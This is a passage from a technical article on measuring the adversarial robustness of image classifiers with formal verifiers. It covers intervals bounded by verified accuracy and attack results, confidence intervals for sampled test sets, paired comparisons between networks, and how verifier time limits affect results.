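Dividing by the number of correctly classified points is sometimes appropriate. Hadad and colleagues draw only from images that the network predicts correctly (or, on TaxiNet, where the output is a number, with a small error). They want to know whether a circuit follows its network, so the network's mistakes are irrelevant. A developer might also want to know how much of a network's ordinary accuracy remains under perturbation.

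Comparing networks by this share can be misleading when their ordinary accuracy differs. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the control network from Xiao and colleagues classifies 64.64% of unaltered images correctly, and a second network, which they call "+RS", classifies 61.12%. Both could have a robust accuracy of 47%, which would mean they resist perturbation on the same number of images. But the share of correctly classified images that resist perturbation would then be 72.7% for the control and 76.9% for "+RS", so "+RS" would appear to be four points ahead even though it makes more mistakes on unaltered images.

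Converting is easy if the paper gives the ordinary accuracy on the same points. Every robust point is correctly classified, so robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by the robust share of the correctly classified points. In the example, 92% × 65.2% is 60%. Both ends of an interval convert the same way. The figures in the middle row don't, because they also leave the undecided points out of the denominator.

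### How far apart two networks can be

Suppose we test networks A and B on the same 1,000 points. As above, the verifier returns 600 proofs and 250 counterexamples for A and leaves 150 points undecided. For B, it finishes more often, returning 650 proofs and 320 counterexamples and leaving 30 points undecided.

| Undecided points | Network A | Network B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as not robust | 60.0% | 65.0% | B |
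| Left out | 70.6% | 67.0% | A |
| Counted as robust | 75.0% | 68.0% | A |

So the convention decides the winner. To find out what the verdicts themselves establish, write R_A and R_B for the two robust accuracies. R_A lies between L_A and U_A, and R_B lies between L_B and U_B. The difference R_A − R_B is smallest when A is as bad as its verdicts allow and B as good, and largest in the opposite case:

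L_A − U_B ≤ R_A − R_B ≤ U_A − L_B.

Here the difference lies between 60 − 68 = −8 and 75 − 65 = +10 percentage points. The width of this range, 18 points, is the sum of the two undecided shares, 15% and 3%. We can be certain that A is more robust on the tested points only if L_A is greater than U_B, meaning A's whole interval lies above B's.

A list of verdicts for each image does not narrow the range, even though both networks were tested on the same images. Let a_i be 1 if A is robust at image i and 0 otherwise, and let b_i be the same for B. The lowest possible a_i is 1 if the verifier proved A robust at that image and 0 otherwise. The highest possible b_i is 0 if the verifier found a counterexample for B there and 1 otherwise. The lowest possible a_i − b_i is therefore the lowest a_i minus the highest b_i. Summed over all images, this is the number of proofs for A minus the number of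 images without a counterexample for B, or 600 − 680 = −80. The sum depends only on these totals, so it doesn't matter which of A's verdicts fall on the same images as which of B's.

Take the 30 points that are undecided for B. They might all be among the 150 that are undecided for A, or none of them might be. Even where the same image is undecided for both, A could fail on it while B is robust, because a verdict about one network says nothing about another. The full −8 to +10 remains possible in both cases. (Matching does help with sampling error, which is a different source of uncertainty.)

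An exception arises when the two sets of answers are linked. If A and B are the same network at radii 0.1 and 0.2, every point that is robust at 0.2 is also robust at 0.1, so R_A is at least as large as R_B no matter how much the two intervals overlap.

### The "+RS" networks and their controls

Xiao and colleagues wanted networks that a verifier can handle quickly. For each dataset and radius they trained a control network and a "+RS" network of the same design. Both had the benefit of several simpler measures for faster verification, such as setting very small weights to zero. The "+RS" training adds a penalty for unstable ReLUs. With l and u again as the lower and upper bounds on a ReLU's input, the penalty is

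−tanh(1 + u · l).

If both bounds on a ReLU's input are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the penalty is close to its minimum of −1. If the bounds straddle zero by a wide margin, the product is strongly negative and the penalty approaches +1. Training with this penalty pushes the two bounds towards the same side of zero. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the average number of unstable ReLUs per image fell from 665.9 to 54.2, and the average solving time from 82.91 to 22.33 seconds.

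Verified accuracy rose in all five settings. Taking the smaller of the two upper bounds for each network, PGD's or the verifier's, produces these intervals, each based on all 10,000 test images:

| Data and radius | Control | "+RS" | Gain in verified accuracy | Possible change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.58–94.45% | 94.33–94.38% | +2.75 points | −0.12 to +2.80 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 86.45–90.71% | 89.79–89.98% | +3.34 points | −0.92 to +3.53 |
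| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.99–83.83% | 80.68–81.70% | +2.69 points | −3.15 to +3.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.53–50.23% | 45.93–47.79% | +0.40 points | −4.30 to +2.26 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.09–31.28% | 20.27–22.74% | +13.18 points | −11.01 to +15.65 |

In all five settings, the "+RS" interval lies entirely inside the control's, so the higher verified accuracy doesn't show that the "+RS" network is more robust. Even at 8/255, where verified accuracy nearly tripled, the control's robust accuracy could be up to 11 points higher or almost 16 points lower.

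The ranking depends on the convention, as it did for A and B. "+RS" wins all five comparisons if undecided images count as not robust, and the control wins all five if they count as robust. If undecided images are left out, "+RS" wins on MNIST at 0.1 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the control wins the other three.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the jump at 8/255 mainly to faster verification, which let the verifier finish far more proofs within the 120-second limit. The drop in the timeout rate from 26.37% to 2.47% supports this explanation. They also warn that too heavy a penalty can reduce what a network is able to learn, and so lower both its robust and verified accuracy.

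The verdicts can't settle who is ahead, but they do show what would have to be true of the control's undecided images for each network to win. At MNIST, 0.1, for example, the control has 9,158 proofs and "+RS" has 9,433. If fewer than 275 of the control's 287 undecided images are robust, the control can't reach 9,433, and "+RS" is ahead. If more than 280 are robust, the control passes the 9,438 images that are the most "+RS" could have. The same calculation for all five settings gives:

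| Data and radius | Control's undecided images | "+RS" is ahead if fewer than this many are robust | Control is ahead if more than this many are robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 287 | 275 (96%) | 280 (98%) |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 426 | 334 (78%) | 353 (83%) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 584 | 269 (46%) | 371 (64%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 470 | 40 (9%) | 226 (48%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2,419 | 1,318 (54%) | 1,565 (65%) |

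The evidence now differs across the five comparisons. On MNIST at 0.1, the control is more robust only if nearly every undecided image is robust, and 13 more counterexamples would prove that "+RS" is more robust. In the solver experiment at the same radius, about a quarter of GLPK's undecided images were breakable. That experiment used a different network and solver, but "+RS" is probably slightly ahead on MNIST at 0.1. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the control seems more likely to be ahead, because "+RS" is sure to be ahead only if fewer than one in ten of the undecided images are robust. At 8/255, the evidence doesn't clearly favour either network.

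Some comparisons in the same set of results are conclusive. Xiao and colleagues also trained "+RS" networks using naive interval arithmetic, which estimates the bounds l and u with less computation but more loosely. On MNIST at ε = 0.2, the resulting network's robust accuracy is between 85.54% and 88.87%, while the ordinary "+RS" network's is between 89.79% and 89.98%. These ranges don't overlap, so the ordinary version is more robust on these images by at least 0.92 percentage points. It also leads by at least 1.56 points on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and by at least 0.60 points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

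In that last setting, even the control certainly has higher robust accuracy than the naive version, because its lower bound of 45.53% exceeds the naive version's upper bound of 45.33%. Yet the verifier needed an average of 21.75 seconds per image for the control and only 6.30 for the naive version, so a network can be much easier to verify and still be less robust.

### Two views of verified accuracy

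One view of these results is that verified accuracy is a poor measure of a network, because it also depends on the verifier and its time budget. Four MNIST networks that Xiao and colleagues trained for ε = 0.1 make the case well. Each adds one measure for faster verification to the one before:

| Training | Verified accuracy | Upper bound | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a penalty on large weights | 82.17% | 95.25% | 21.99 s |
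| Small weights also set to zero | 89.13% | 94.93% | 11.71 s |
| Rarely needed ReLUs also removed (the control) | 91.58% | 94.45% | 6.43 s |
| Penalty on unstable ReLUs also added ("+RS") | 94.33% | 94.38% | 0.49 s |

Verified accuracy rises by 12 points from the first row to the last. But each interval lies inside the one above it, and all four contain 94.35%, so the networks' robust accuracy may not have improved at all. A reader who saw only the verified accuracies would infer a large, steady improvement in robustness.

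A poor match between network and verifier can have a larger effect. Xiao and colleagues describe two incomplete methods from 2018, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Wong and Kolter, each with its own training procedure. When Raghunathan and colleagues applied either method to a network trained for the other, it proved less than 10% of the images robust. Such a result is little evidence of how easily an attacker could fool the network. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) report in *CTBench* that researchers still often evaluate training methods for certified robustness with different certification methods, different training schedules and poorly tuned settings, which makes the published results hard to compare. They built a common library and tested the methods under the same conditions.

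The opposite view is that a timeout should count as a failure. A proof guarantees that no attack within the radius can change the prediction, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. An undecided image may be just as robust, but someone who needs a guarantee can't rely on that. On this view, making a network easier to verify is a real improvement even if its robust accuracy stays the same. With 120 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the verifier proves 709 images robust for the control network and 2,027 for the "+RS" network.

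The "+RS" network gained 1,318 proofs, but it classifies 1,024 fewer unaltered images correctly than the control (4,045 against 5,069). Whether that is a good trade depends on what the user needs, and reporting only verified accuracy would hide the loss.

Both views are correct, but they answer different questions. Verified accuracy is the right figure for how many guarantees a network, a verifier and a time budget deliver together. To show that one network is harder to fool than another, its lower bound on robust accuracy has to exceed the other's upper bound, so a higher verified accuracy isn't enough.

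## Testing a sample and stating a confidence interval

Most of the intervals above cover all 10,000 test images. Many studies verify only the first 100, 200 or 1,000, because verifying the rest would take weeks or months. Their percentages therefore have sampling error as well as uncertainty from undecided points. The two need to be treated separately, because a longer time limit can settle undecided points but doesn't reduce sampling error.

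### Why studies stop at 100 or 1,000 images

For each image, the verifier that Xiao and colleagues used builds a system of equations and then solves it. On the adversarially trained MNIST network for which it proved 19 of the first 100 images robust, building took 651 seconds on average and solving took 2,970, or about an hour in total. At that rate, one machine needs just over four days for 100 images and would need more than a year for all 10,000.

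Building the verification problem can take longer than solving it. On a larger "+RS" network for MNIST at ε = 0.1, building took 157 seconds per image and solving took only 0.27 seconds, so the full test set would have taken 18 days. Xiao and colleagues therefore stopped at 1,000 images for their larger networks.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes rules that cap the sum of all time limits in one benchmark at six hours, which is enough for 100 images at 3.6 minutes each.

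### Fixed prefixes, random samples and filtered sets

If everyone tests a fixed prefix, which is the first n images in the test file, they all use the same images without having to exchange a list, and nobody can pick images that suit their network. But the usual confidence intervals assume a random sample, and a prefix behaves like one only if the order of the file is unrelated to how hard the images are.

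The first 100 images of a test set may not represent the rest, and MNIST gives some reason to check. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that the training and test digits in the original collection came from two different populations. MNIST's creators reshuffled the two sources, and the exact procedure was lost until researchers recently reconstructed it. If a test file lists one source before the other, its first 100 images represent only one of them. A quick check is to run an attack on the whole test set and compare attack accuracy on the first 100 images with accuracy on the rest. A large difference means that the first 100 are unusual.

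In a simple random sample, every image has the same chance of selection, so the formulas below apply directly. If the researchers publish the list of images or the random seed, others can test the same images.

A filtered set excludes images because of how the network or a verifier behaves on them. This suits a comparison of verifiers, since images that every tool settles at once, or that no tool could prove, don't help to rank the tools. But the share of a filtered set that a verifier solves is not an estimate of robust accuracy, even if the researchers drew the set at random from the images that remained after filtering.

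### What the ViT set measures

The 2025 competition included a filtered set of CIFAR-10 images for two Vision Transformers (ViTs), image classifiers that cut a picture into patches and compute how the patches relate to each other. The radius was 1/255. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce the proposers' description of the filter. The proposers dropped every image for which PGD found a counterexample with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and every image that a fast incomplete bound could prove robust. They then drew 100 of the remaining images at random for each network and set a time limit of 100 seconds per image.

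The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 125 of the 200 images robust, or 62.5%. Two other verifiers, PyRAT and NeuralSAT, proved 41.5% and 33.5% of them robust. No tool found a counterexample, which is unsurprising after such a thorough attack.

The solved share of 62.5% is not a robust accuracy, or even a lower bound on one. Robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, and the two networks classify only 59.78% and 62.21% of unaltered images correctly. The solved share is higher than both because the filter removed the misclassified images along with the other breakable ones.

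To get from the solved share to a verified accuracy, we need to know how many images each part of the filter removed. Let a be the share of the test set that PGD broke, c the share that the fast bound proved, and s the share of the remaining images that the complete verifier proves. Then

verified accuracy = c + (1 − a − c) · s.

If s = 62.5%, a network with a = 45% and c = 30% would have a verified accuracy of about 46%. With a = 55% and c = 10%, the verified accuracy would be about 32%. The competition report gives neither a nor c, so readers can't calculate a verified accuracy from the ViT results. Ladner and colleagues list the same set among the benchmarks of the 2026 competition, so the problem remains current.

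Other sets in the 2025 competition used different filters. For CIFAR-100, the proposers removed images that the fast bound could prove but kept some with known counterexamples, about 18% of the set, to catch tools that issue false proofs. On that set, α,β-CROWN "solved" 64.5% of 200 images, with 100 proofs and 29 counterexamples. This share therefore includes images on which the network is certainly not robust.

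One paper can select images in several ways. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024), which introduced the method behind the ViT benchmark, counts proofs among the first 100 test images for its MNIST networks and among filtered images for CIFAR-10. The table for these MNIST networks and a later one that includes ViTs each have a row called "upper bound". For MNIST, the row gives the number of images that PGD failed to break. For four ViTs, it gives the number of images left after filtering out the easy and the impossible ones (67, 92, 72 and 69), so "67" does not mean an attack accuracy of 67%.

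### From a count to an interval

Suppose we draw n images at random and the verifier proves x of them robust, so the observed share is p = x/n. The true share is the verified accuracy that the same verifier, with the same time limit, would reach on all the images. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true share in about 95% of repeated samples.

The simplest formula is the Wald interval, which *Cold Case* (2019), a study of the MNIST test set, uses for its error rates:

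p ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

It works badly when n is small or p is close to 0 or 1. The Wilson interval is better. It contains every possible true share that the observed count does not contradict at the chosen level, and it has a closed form:

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. For x observed proofs, its lower limit is the share at which x or more proofs would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper limit is the share at which x or fewer would. The interval covers the true share at least 95% of the time whatever that share is, and usually more often, so it tends to be wider than necessary. The Wilson interval's coverage is close to 95% on average but falls below 95% for some true shares.

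For the 19 proofs in 100 images that Xiao and colleagues report, the three methods give:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Wald | 11.3% to 26.7% |
| Wilson | 12.5% to 27.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 11.8% to 28.1% |

All three treat the first 100 images as if they were a random sample, and they apply only to the verified accuracy. The verifier left 77 of the 100 undecided, so the network's robust accuracy could be far above 27.8%.

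The methods differ most when a count is zero. On the larger "+RS" network for MNIST at ε = 0.1, the verifier settled all of the first 1,000 images. The Wald interval for the undecided share is then 0% to 0%, which would rule out timeouts on any other image. The Wilson interval is 0% to 0.38%, which is consistent with a few dozen timeouts in the full test set.

### The test set or the distribution behind it

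A sample can support a claim about the 10,000 test images or about all the images that might come from the same source. *Active Surrogate Estimators*, by Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, distinguishes a model's average loss over a finite pool of test points from its average loss over the distribution that produced the pool. It notes that the error from having a finite pool shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the size of the pool.

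If the claim is about the test set, testing a large part of it leaves less to guess. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, give the variance of the mean of a simple random sample as

(1 − n/N) · S²/n,

where S² is the variance of the individual results across the whole test set. The factor 1 − n/N is the finite-population correction, and the margin of error shrinks by its square root. For 100 images out of 10,000, that multiplies the margin by 0.995, which is negligible. For 1,000 images the multiplier is 0.949, for 5,000 it is 0.707, and for all 10,000 it is zero.

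If the claim is about the distribution the test set was drawn from, the finite population correction doesn't apply, and even verifying every test image leaves sampling error. Tjeng and colleagues found a robust accuracy of 95.62% for an MNIST network at ε = 0.1. That figure is exact for the test set, but as an estimate of robust accuracy on new digits from the same distribution, it has a 95% Wilson interval of 95.2% to 96.0%.

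This second use also assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the network. Researchers have worked with the standard MNIST test set for decades, and if they keep the networks that do best on it, the measured accuracy will tend to be too high. A confidence interval doesn't account for this bias. *Cold Case* tested for it using 50,000 digits from the original test set that are missing from the standard one.

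### An attack on every image and a verifier on a few

An attack is usually much faster than a complete verifier, so researchers often run it on more images. For the adversarially trained network, Xiao and colleagues report a verified accuracy of 19.00% and a PGD accuracy of 95.04%. Accuracy on 100 images is always a whole percentage, so they must have run PGD on more images, presumably all 10,000.

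"Between 19.00% and 95.04%" is therefore not a sandwich interval for either set of images. On the full test set, 95.04% is a valid upper bound, but 19.00% is only an estimate of the verified accuracy and could be too high.

The two figures can still be combined into a range for the full test set. The lower end comes from a sample, so it needs a confidence limit, which is 12.5% by the Wilson method. The upper end needs none, because PGD was run on every image and its counterexamples are certain. The range is therefore 12.5% to 95.04%, and only the lower end can be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

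When the attack and the verifier cover the same images, their results can also be checked against each other. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* points out that an earlier paper reported 96 verified images out of 100 for a network with sigmoid activations, although PGD left only 92 unbroken. At least four of the 96 proofs must therefore be wrong. This conclusion would not follow if PGD had run on all 10,000 images and left 92% unbroken. The Wilson interval for 96 of 100 runs from 90.2% to 98.4%, so a lucky sample could then explain the difference.

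### Adding the undecided points

Suppose we draw 200 test images at random, and the verifier and an attack together prove 120 robust, break 60 and leave 20 undecided. Robust accuracy on these 200 images is certainly between 60% and 70%. To estimate it for the whole test set, we need to allow for sampling error at both ends of that range.

The interval runs from the proved share, 120 of 200 (60%), to the unbroken share, 140 of 200 (70%). With z = 1.96, the lower Wilson limit for the proved share is 53.1% and the upper Wilson limit for the unbroken share is 75.9%, so the interval widens to about 53% to 76%. Each limit is one-sided and fails in about 2.5% of samples, so the probability that either fails is at most about 5%. The Clopper–Pearson limits are slightly wider, at 52.9% and 76.3%.

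The inner limits are irrelevant here. The upper limit on the proved share bounds verified accuracy, but robust accuracy can be higher than that limit because undecided points may also be robust. If a paper reports "60% ± 7 points" for this sample, the interval is for verified accuracy, and 67% is not an upper limit on robust accuracy.

The interval from 53% to 76% is designed to contain the test set's whole sandwich interval, from its verified accuracy to its upper bound. *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) points out that a narrower interval is enough if we only want to cover the true value. When the sandwich interval is wide, the true value can't be close to both ends. If it is near the upper end, the lower limit would have to be wrong by the whole width to exclude it. Each limit can therefore have the full 5% error, which lowers z from 1.96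 to 1.645.

Their worked example is an average with missing answers, like the survey described earlier. If we score each robust image 1 and every other image 0, robust accuracy is the average score, and the undecided images are the missing answers.

The lower value of z causes trouble when the interval is narrow. If no image is undecided, the two ends coincide and z has to be 1.96 again. With a fixed value of 1.645, a few undecided images would make the confidence interval shorter than it would be with none. Imbens and Manski avoid this with a value C that depends on the width:

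Φ( C + √n · Δ/σ ) − Φ(−C) = 0.95.

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, Δ is the estimated undecided share, and σ is the larger of the two standard deviations √(L(1 − L)) and √(U(1 − U)). The interval extends from L − C·√(L(1 − L)/n) to U + C·√(U(1 − U)/n). In the example, Δ is 0.10 and √n · Δ/σ is about 2.9, which is large enough to reduce C to 1.645 and gives an interval of 54.3% to 75.3%. Setting C to 1.96 instead gives 53.2% to 76.4%, which is about one percentage point wider at each end. With only 2 undecided images instead of 20, C would be about 1.84.

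Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, showed that Imbens and Manski's final result relies on an unstated assumption that the estimate of the width becomes unusually precise as the true width approaches zero. An estimated undecided share satisfies this assumption because its variance, Δ(1 − Δ)/n, approaches zero as Δ does, so the objection matters more for other applications.

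For most verification papers, the wider interval is probably better. It extends only about a percentage point further at each end, and readers can use either limit separately, the lower as a cautious limit on verified accuracy and the upper as a cautious limit on the unbroken share. Readers who need only a lower limit on robustness can use a one-sided limit with z = 1.645, which is 54.2% by the Wilson method.

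### Sampling only the hard images

Faster methods can settle most images in a simple random sample, so the complete verifier adds nothing on those. A two-stage design runs the faster methods on every image, then samples for the complete verifier only from the images left undecided.

Take a test set of 10,000 images. An attack breaks 3,500 and a fast incomplete bound proves 5,000 robust. Of the other 1,500, we draw 200 at random for the complete verifier, which proves 120, breaks 30 and leaves 50 undecided. Scaling these up to the 1,500 gives

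L = (5,000 + 1,500 × 120/200) / 10,000 = 59.00%

U = 1 − (3,500 + 1,500 × 30/200) / 10,000 = 62.75%.

Only the sampled part has sampling error, and it makes up 15% of the test set. The margin on the lower end is

1.96 × 0.15 × √( 0.6 × 0.4/200 × (1 − 200/1,500) ) = 0.95 percentage points.

At the upper end, the same calculation with 0.85 and 0.15 gives 0.69 points, so the 95% interval for the test set's robust accuracy is about 58.1% to 63.4%.

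With 200 images drawn from the whole test set, the margin on the lower end would be nearly 7 points. This comparison flatters the two-stage design, though, because the cheap methods would settle most of those 200 images and the complete verifier would have to run on only about 30. A fairer comparison holds the number of complete runs constant:

| Design | Complete runs | Margin on the lower end |
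|---|---|---|
| 200 images from the whole set | about 30 | 6.75 points |
| 1,333 images from the whole set | about 200 | 2.46 points |
| Two-stage, 200 of the 1,500 hard images | 200 | 0.95 points |

The two-stage design still has less than half the margin for the same number of complete runs. It also requires running the attack and the fast bound on all 10,000 images, but this usually takes little compute compared with the complete runs.

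Without any sampling, we know that 5,120 of the 10,000 images are proved robust and 3,530 are broken, so robust accuracy on the test set is certainly between 51.2% and 64.7%. A paper can print this range next to the estimated one for readers who distrust the estimate. For a claim about the distribution behind the test set, the estimated interval must be wider, because the 10,000 images are themselves a sample. The margin on its lower end rises from 0.95 to about 1.35 points.

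This design is a form of stratified sampling, which divides the test set into groups, or strata, and samples each one separately. Under Neyman allocation, each group's share of the sample is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its results. Once the fast methods have settled 8,500 images, those images add no sampling variation, so the whole sample should go to the other 1,500.

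We could divide the 1,500 again, for example by how close the fast bound came to a proof. Fogliato and colleagues show that, for large groups, sampling each in proportion to its size never gives a larger expected error than simple random sampling. Neyman allocation can reduce the error further, but it can do worse than simple random sampling if its estimates of the groups' standard deviations are badly wrong. The benefit of stratified sampling also depends on how well the groups predict the results. The same researchers used it to estimate the ordinary accuracy of image classifiers, where the laborious step is labelling images by hand. It cut the number of labels needed about tenfold on CIFAR-10 and fivefold on a set of car photographs, but saved nothing on a third dataset.

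Kossen and colleagues go further and train a second model to predict the loss on every unmeasured point. They choose each new point to improve these predictions, then average the predictions over the whole pool. Their method needed fewer labels than earlier ones, but they acknowledge that its theoretical guarantees are weaker, since the error depends on how good the second model is. This seems a poor fit for verified accuracy, which people report because it rests on proofs rather than on predictions that the verifier would succeed.

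The ViT set is close to a two-stage design, with its filter as the first stage and the random draw of 100 images per network as the second. If the proposers published how many test images PGD broke and how many the fast bound proved for each network, anyone could use that network's results to estimate its verified accuracy with a margin of error.

### More images or longer runs

Undecided images and sampling error both widen the final interval, and reducing either uses the same computing time. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of images, so halving it takes four times as many. Apart from random variation, the undecided share falls only with longer runs or better tools, not with more images.

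In the example with 20 undecided images out of 200, the final interval runs from 53.1% to 75.9%, a width of 22.8 points. Ten of these points come from the undecided images and the rest from sampling error. Testing 800 images with the same proportions would give an interval from 56.6% to 73.1%, a width of 16.5 points. If we instead resolved all 20 undecided images in the original sample and found 12 of them robust, the Wilson interval for 132 out of 200 would run from 59.2% to 72.2%, a width of 13 points.

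Testing 600 more images may take about as much computing time as running the 20 undecided images for longer. The extra images would bring about 60 more timeouts, and the time spent on those would let the 20 undecided images run for four times the original limit. Whether that would settle them depends on how the verifier's solving times are distributed.

The adversarially trained network from Xiao and colleagues had 77 undecided images out of 100 after an hour on each. Testing all 10,000 would have taken more than a year of computing time and probably left an interval more than 70 points wide. Their larger "+RS" network for MNIST at ε = 0.1 had no undecided images among the first 1,000, so a longer time limit would not have changed the result. Its verified accuracy of 95.60% has a Wilson interval of 94.1% to 96.7%, which only testing more images can narrow.

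Most results are in between. For the larger "+RS" network at ε = 0.3, the verifier proved 596 of the first 1,000 images robust and 163 not robust, so robust accuracy on those images is 59.6% to 83.7%. Accounting for sampling error widens the range to between 56.5% and 85.9%. Undecided images account for 24 of the 29 percentage points in that range, so running the verifier longer is more useful here too than testing more images.

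### Two networks on the same sample

Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a weak way to compare networks tested on the same images. An image that is hard for one network is often hard for the other, so much of the sampling error affects both results equally and cancels in the difference between them.

*Cold Case* describes a paired test for two classifiers. It ignores the images on which they agree. Applied to verified accuracy, let n₁ be the number of images that the verifier proves robust only for network A, and n₂ the number it proves only for network B. A has the higher verified accuracy, with 95% confidence, if

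n₁ − n₂ > 1.645 · √(n₁ + n₂).

Suppose the verifier proves 700 of 1,000 images for A and 680 for B. Each share has a margin of almost 3 points, so the two intervals overlap widely. If the 20-image lead comes from 40 images proved only for A and 20 proved only for B, the threshold is 1.645 × √60 = 12.7, and the lead is larger than chance would explain. If it comes from 160 images proved only for A and 140 proved only for B, the threshold is 28.5 and the test is inconclusive. Both cases give the same totals, so a paper has to publish the verdict for each image, or at least n₁ and n₂.

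The test for robust accuracy must treat undecided images in the way least favourable to A. Then n₁ is the number of images proved for A and broken for B, and n₂ is the number neither proved for A nor broken for B. If A has 700 proofs and B has 660 unbroken images, with n₁ = 90 and n₂ = 50, the difference of 40 exceeds the threshold of 19.5, so A is more robust even if all of its undecided images are breakable and all of B's are robust.

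The tools' totals are sometimes enough to show that a lead is conclusive. On the ViT set, α,β-CROWN proved 42 more images than PyRAT. α,β-CROWN left 75 images unproved, so PyRAT proved at most 75 that α,β-CROWN did not. Even if PyRAT proved all 75, n₁ would be 117, n₂ would be 75 and the threshold would be 22.8, so the lead is conclusive for hard images of this kind. PyRAT's lead of 16 over NeuralSAT is not conclusive from the totals alone. The threshold is about 20 if the sets of images the two tools proved overlap as little as possible, and it falls below 16 only if their results differ on fewer than 95 images.

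Paired comparisons are a good reason to use a fixed prefix or a published random sample, since two groups can then test their networks on the same images without coordinating. Paired results are also less affected when researchers reuse a test set. *Cold Case* argues that if people repeatedly select models on the same images, their decisions about which model is better should remain valid far longer than the error rates.

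## Choosing the time limit

Both ends of a sandwich interval depend on how long the verifier can spend on each point. The studies described so far used limits from 45 seconds to an hour, and the same network's verified accuracy can vary widely across that range. Readers therefore need to know the limit, what it covered and how much a longer one might have changed the results.

### The bounds as functions of the limit

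L(T) and U(T) are the verified accuracy and the upper bound that a verifier reaches with a time limit of T. As T grows, L(T) rises and U(T) falls. Each new verdict moves one of them by 1/N, where N is the number of test points, and the gap between them is the share of points that need longer than T. With unlimited memory and exact arithmetic, the two curves would eventually meet at the robust accuracy.

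Researchers often show this progress in a cactus plot. They sort the decided points from fastest to slowest, then plot the number decided on the horizontal axis and the time, usually on a logarithmic scale, on the vertical axis. The curve typically stays low for the easy points and rises sharply for the hard ones.

A cactus plot usually counts proofs and counterexamples together, so it shows how wide the interval is at each T but not where it lies. Two networks with robust accuracies of 90% and 10% could have identical plots. Drawing L(T) and U(T) as separate curves avoids this problem.

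The plot can also make a tool look better than it is if it includes wrong verdicts. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran eight general-purpose verifiers for C programs on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known correct verdicts. The tool CBMC reached a verdict on 492 of them, far more than any other, but 121 of its verdicts were wrong.

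### Why each doubling tends to settle fewer points

Each split can double the number of open cases, so doubling the time limit may allow only one more level of splitting. With the extra time, the verifier can settle the points that needed exactly that level. If fewer points need each further level, the verifier settles fewer additional points with each doubling.

Tjeng and colleagues report how many nodes their solver explored per image, where a node is one case in the search and requires solving one linear program. Node counts are only a rough substitute for seconds, but they show how unequal the images are:

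| MNIST network | Timed out | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-MLP_B, ε = 0.1 | 0% | 0 | 1 | 2,129 | 11,625 | 103,481 |
| LP_d-CNN_A, ε = 0.4 | 0% | 1 | 79 | 932 | 3,455 | 43,274 |
| Adv-CNN_A, ε = 0.1 | 3.00% | 0 | 201 | 20,195 | 31,559 | 50,360 |
| SDP_d-MLP_A, ε = 0.1 | 16.45% | 39 | 17,608 | 27,120 | 29,770 | 29,887 |

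A median of zero means the solver settled at least half of the images without splitting. On Adv-MLP_B, one image accounted for about 12% of all the nodes explored for the 10,000 images.

The second row shows the diminishing returns. If the limit applied to nodes instead of seconds, raising it from 1 to 79 would settle another 40% of the images, or about 6.3 percentage points per doubling. Each further doubling would settle another 2.5% of the images between 79 and 932 nodes, 0.5% between 932 and 3,455, and about 0.03% from there to the maximum.

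On some networks, verifiers settle very few images after the first few seconds. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) ran three verifiers with a limit of 600 seconds per image. On their Marabou benchmark, which has 500 images and a small CIFAR-10 network, α,β-CROWN settled 193 images, VeriNet 176 and Oval 187, but each settled only 11 to 15 of them after the first ten seconds. Raising the limit from 10 to 600 seconds therefore settled only another 2% or 3% of the 500 images. If every unsettled run used its full 600 seconds, about 99% of α,β-CROWN's computing time went to runs that produced no verdict.

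Other networks benefit more from a longer limit. On an MNIST network with five layers of 100 units, the same calculation gives an average of 67 seconds for the runs that α,β-CROWN settled, compared with 10.5 seconds for Marabou. A ten-second limit would have lost many more verdicts there.

### Why the curve beyond T is unsafe to extrapolate

The share of points undecided at a time limit T does not determine how many a longer limit would settle. Suppose 10% are undecided at T. If each doubling of the time limit settles a fifth of the remaining points, 8% will be undecided at 2T and 6.4% at 4T. If the verifier instead settles 90% of the remaining points in every further period of length T, only 1% will be undecided at 2T and 0.01% at 4T. The part of the curve before T may favour one of these patterns, but the points still undecided are the hardest ones and may behave differently from those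 already settled.

The limit also distorts the upper tail of the node counts. On SDP_d-MLP_A, 1,645 images hit the 1,200-second limit, so their counts include only the nodes explored before the solver stopped. The largest count is only 1.7 times the 90th percentile, which makes the hard images look similar. On Adv-MLP_B, where every run finished, the largest count is almost 50 times the 99th percentile.

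Running times are hard to predict even after a run has started. Kaulen and colleagues trained a model to predict total running time from measurements taken during the first ten seconds. For α,β-CROWN on the five-layer MNIST network, ordering the images by predicted time gave nearly the same order as their actual times (rank correlation 0.95). But on Marabou, the predictions for all three verifiers had a larger squared error than simply predicting the average time for every image. They concluded that the method did not generalise well enough to be useful.

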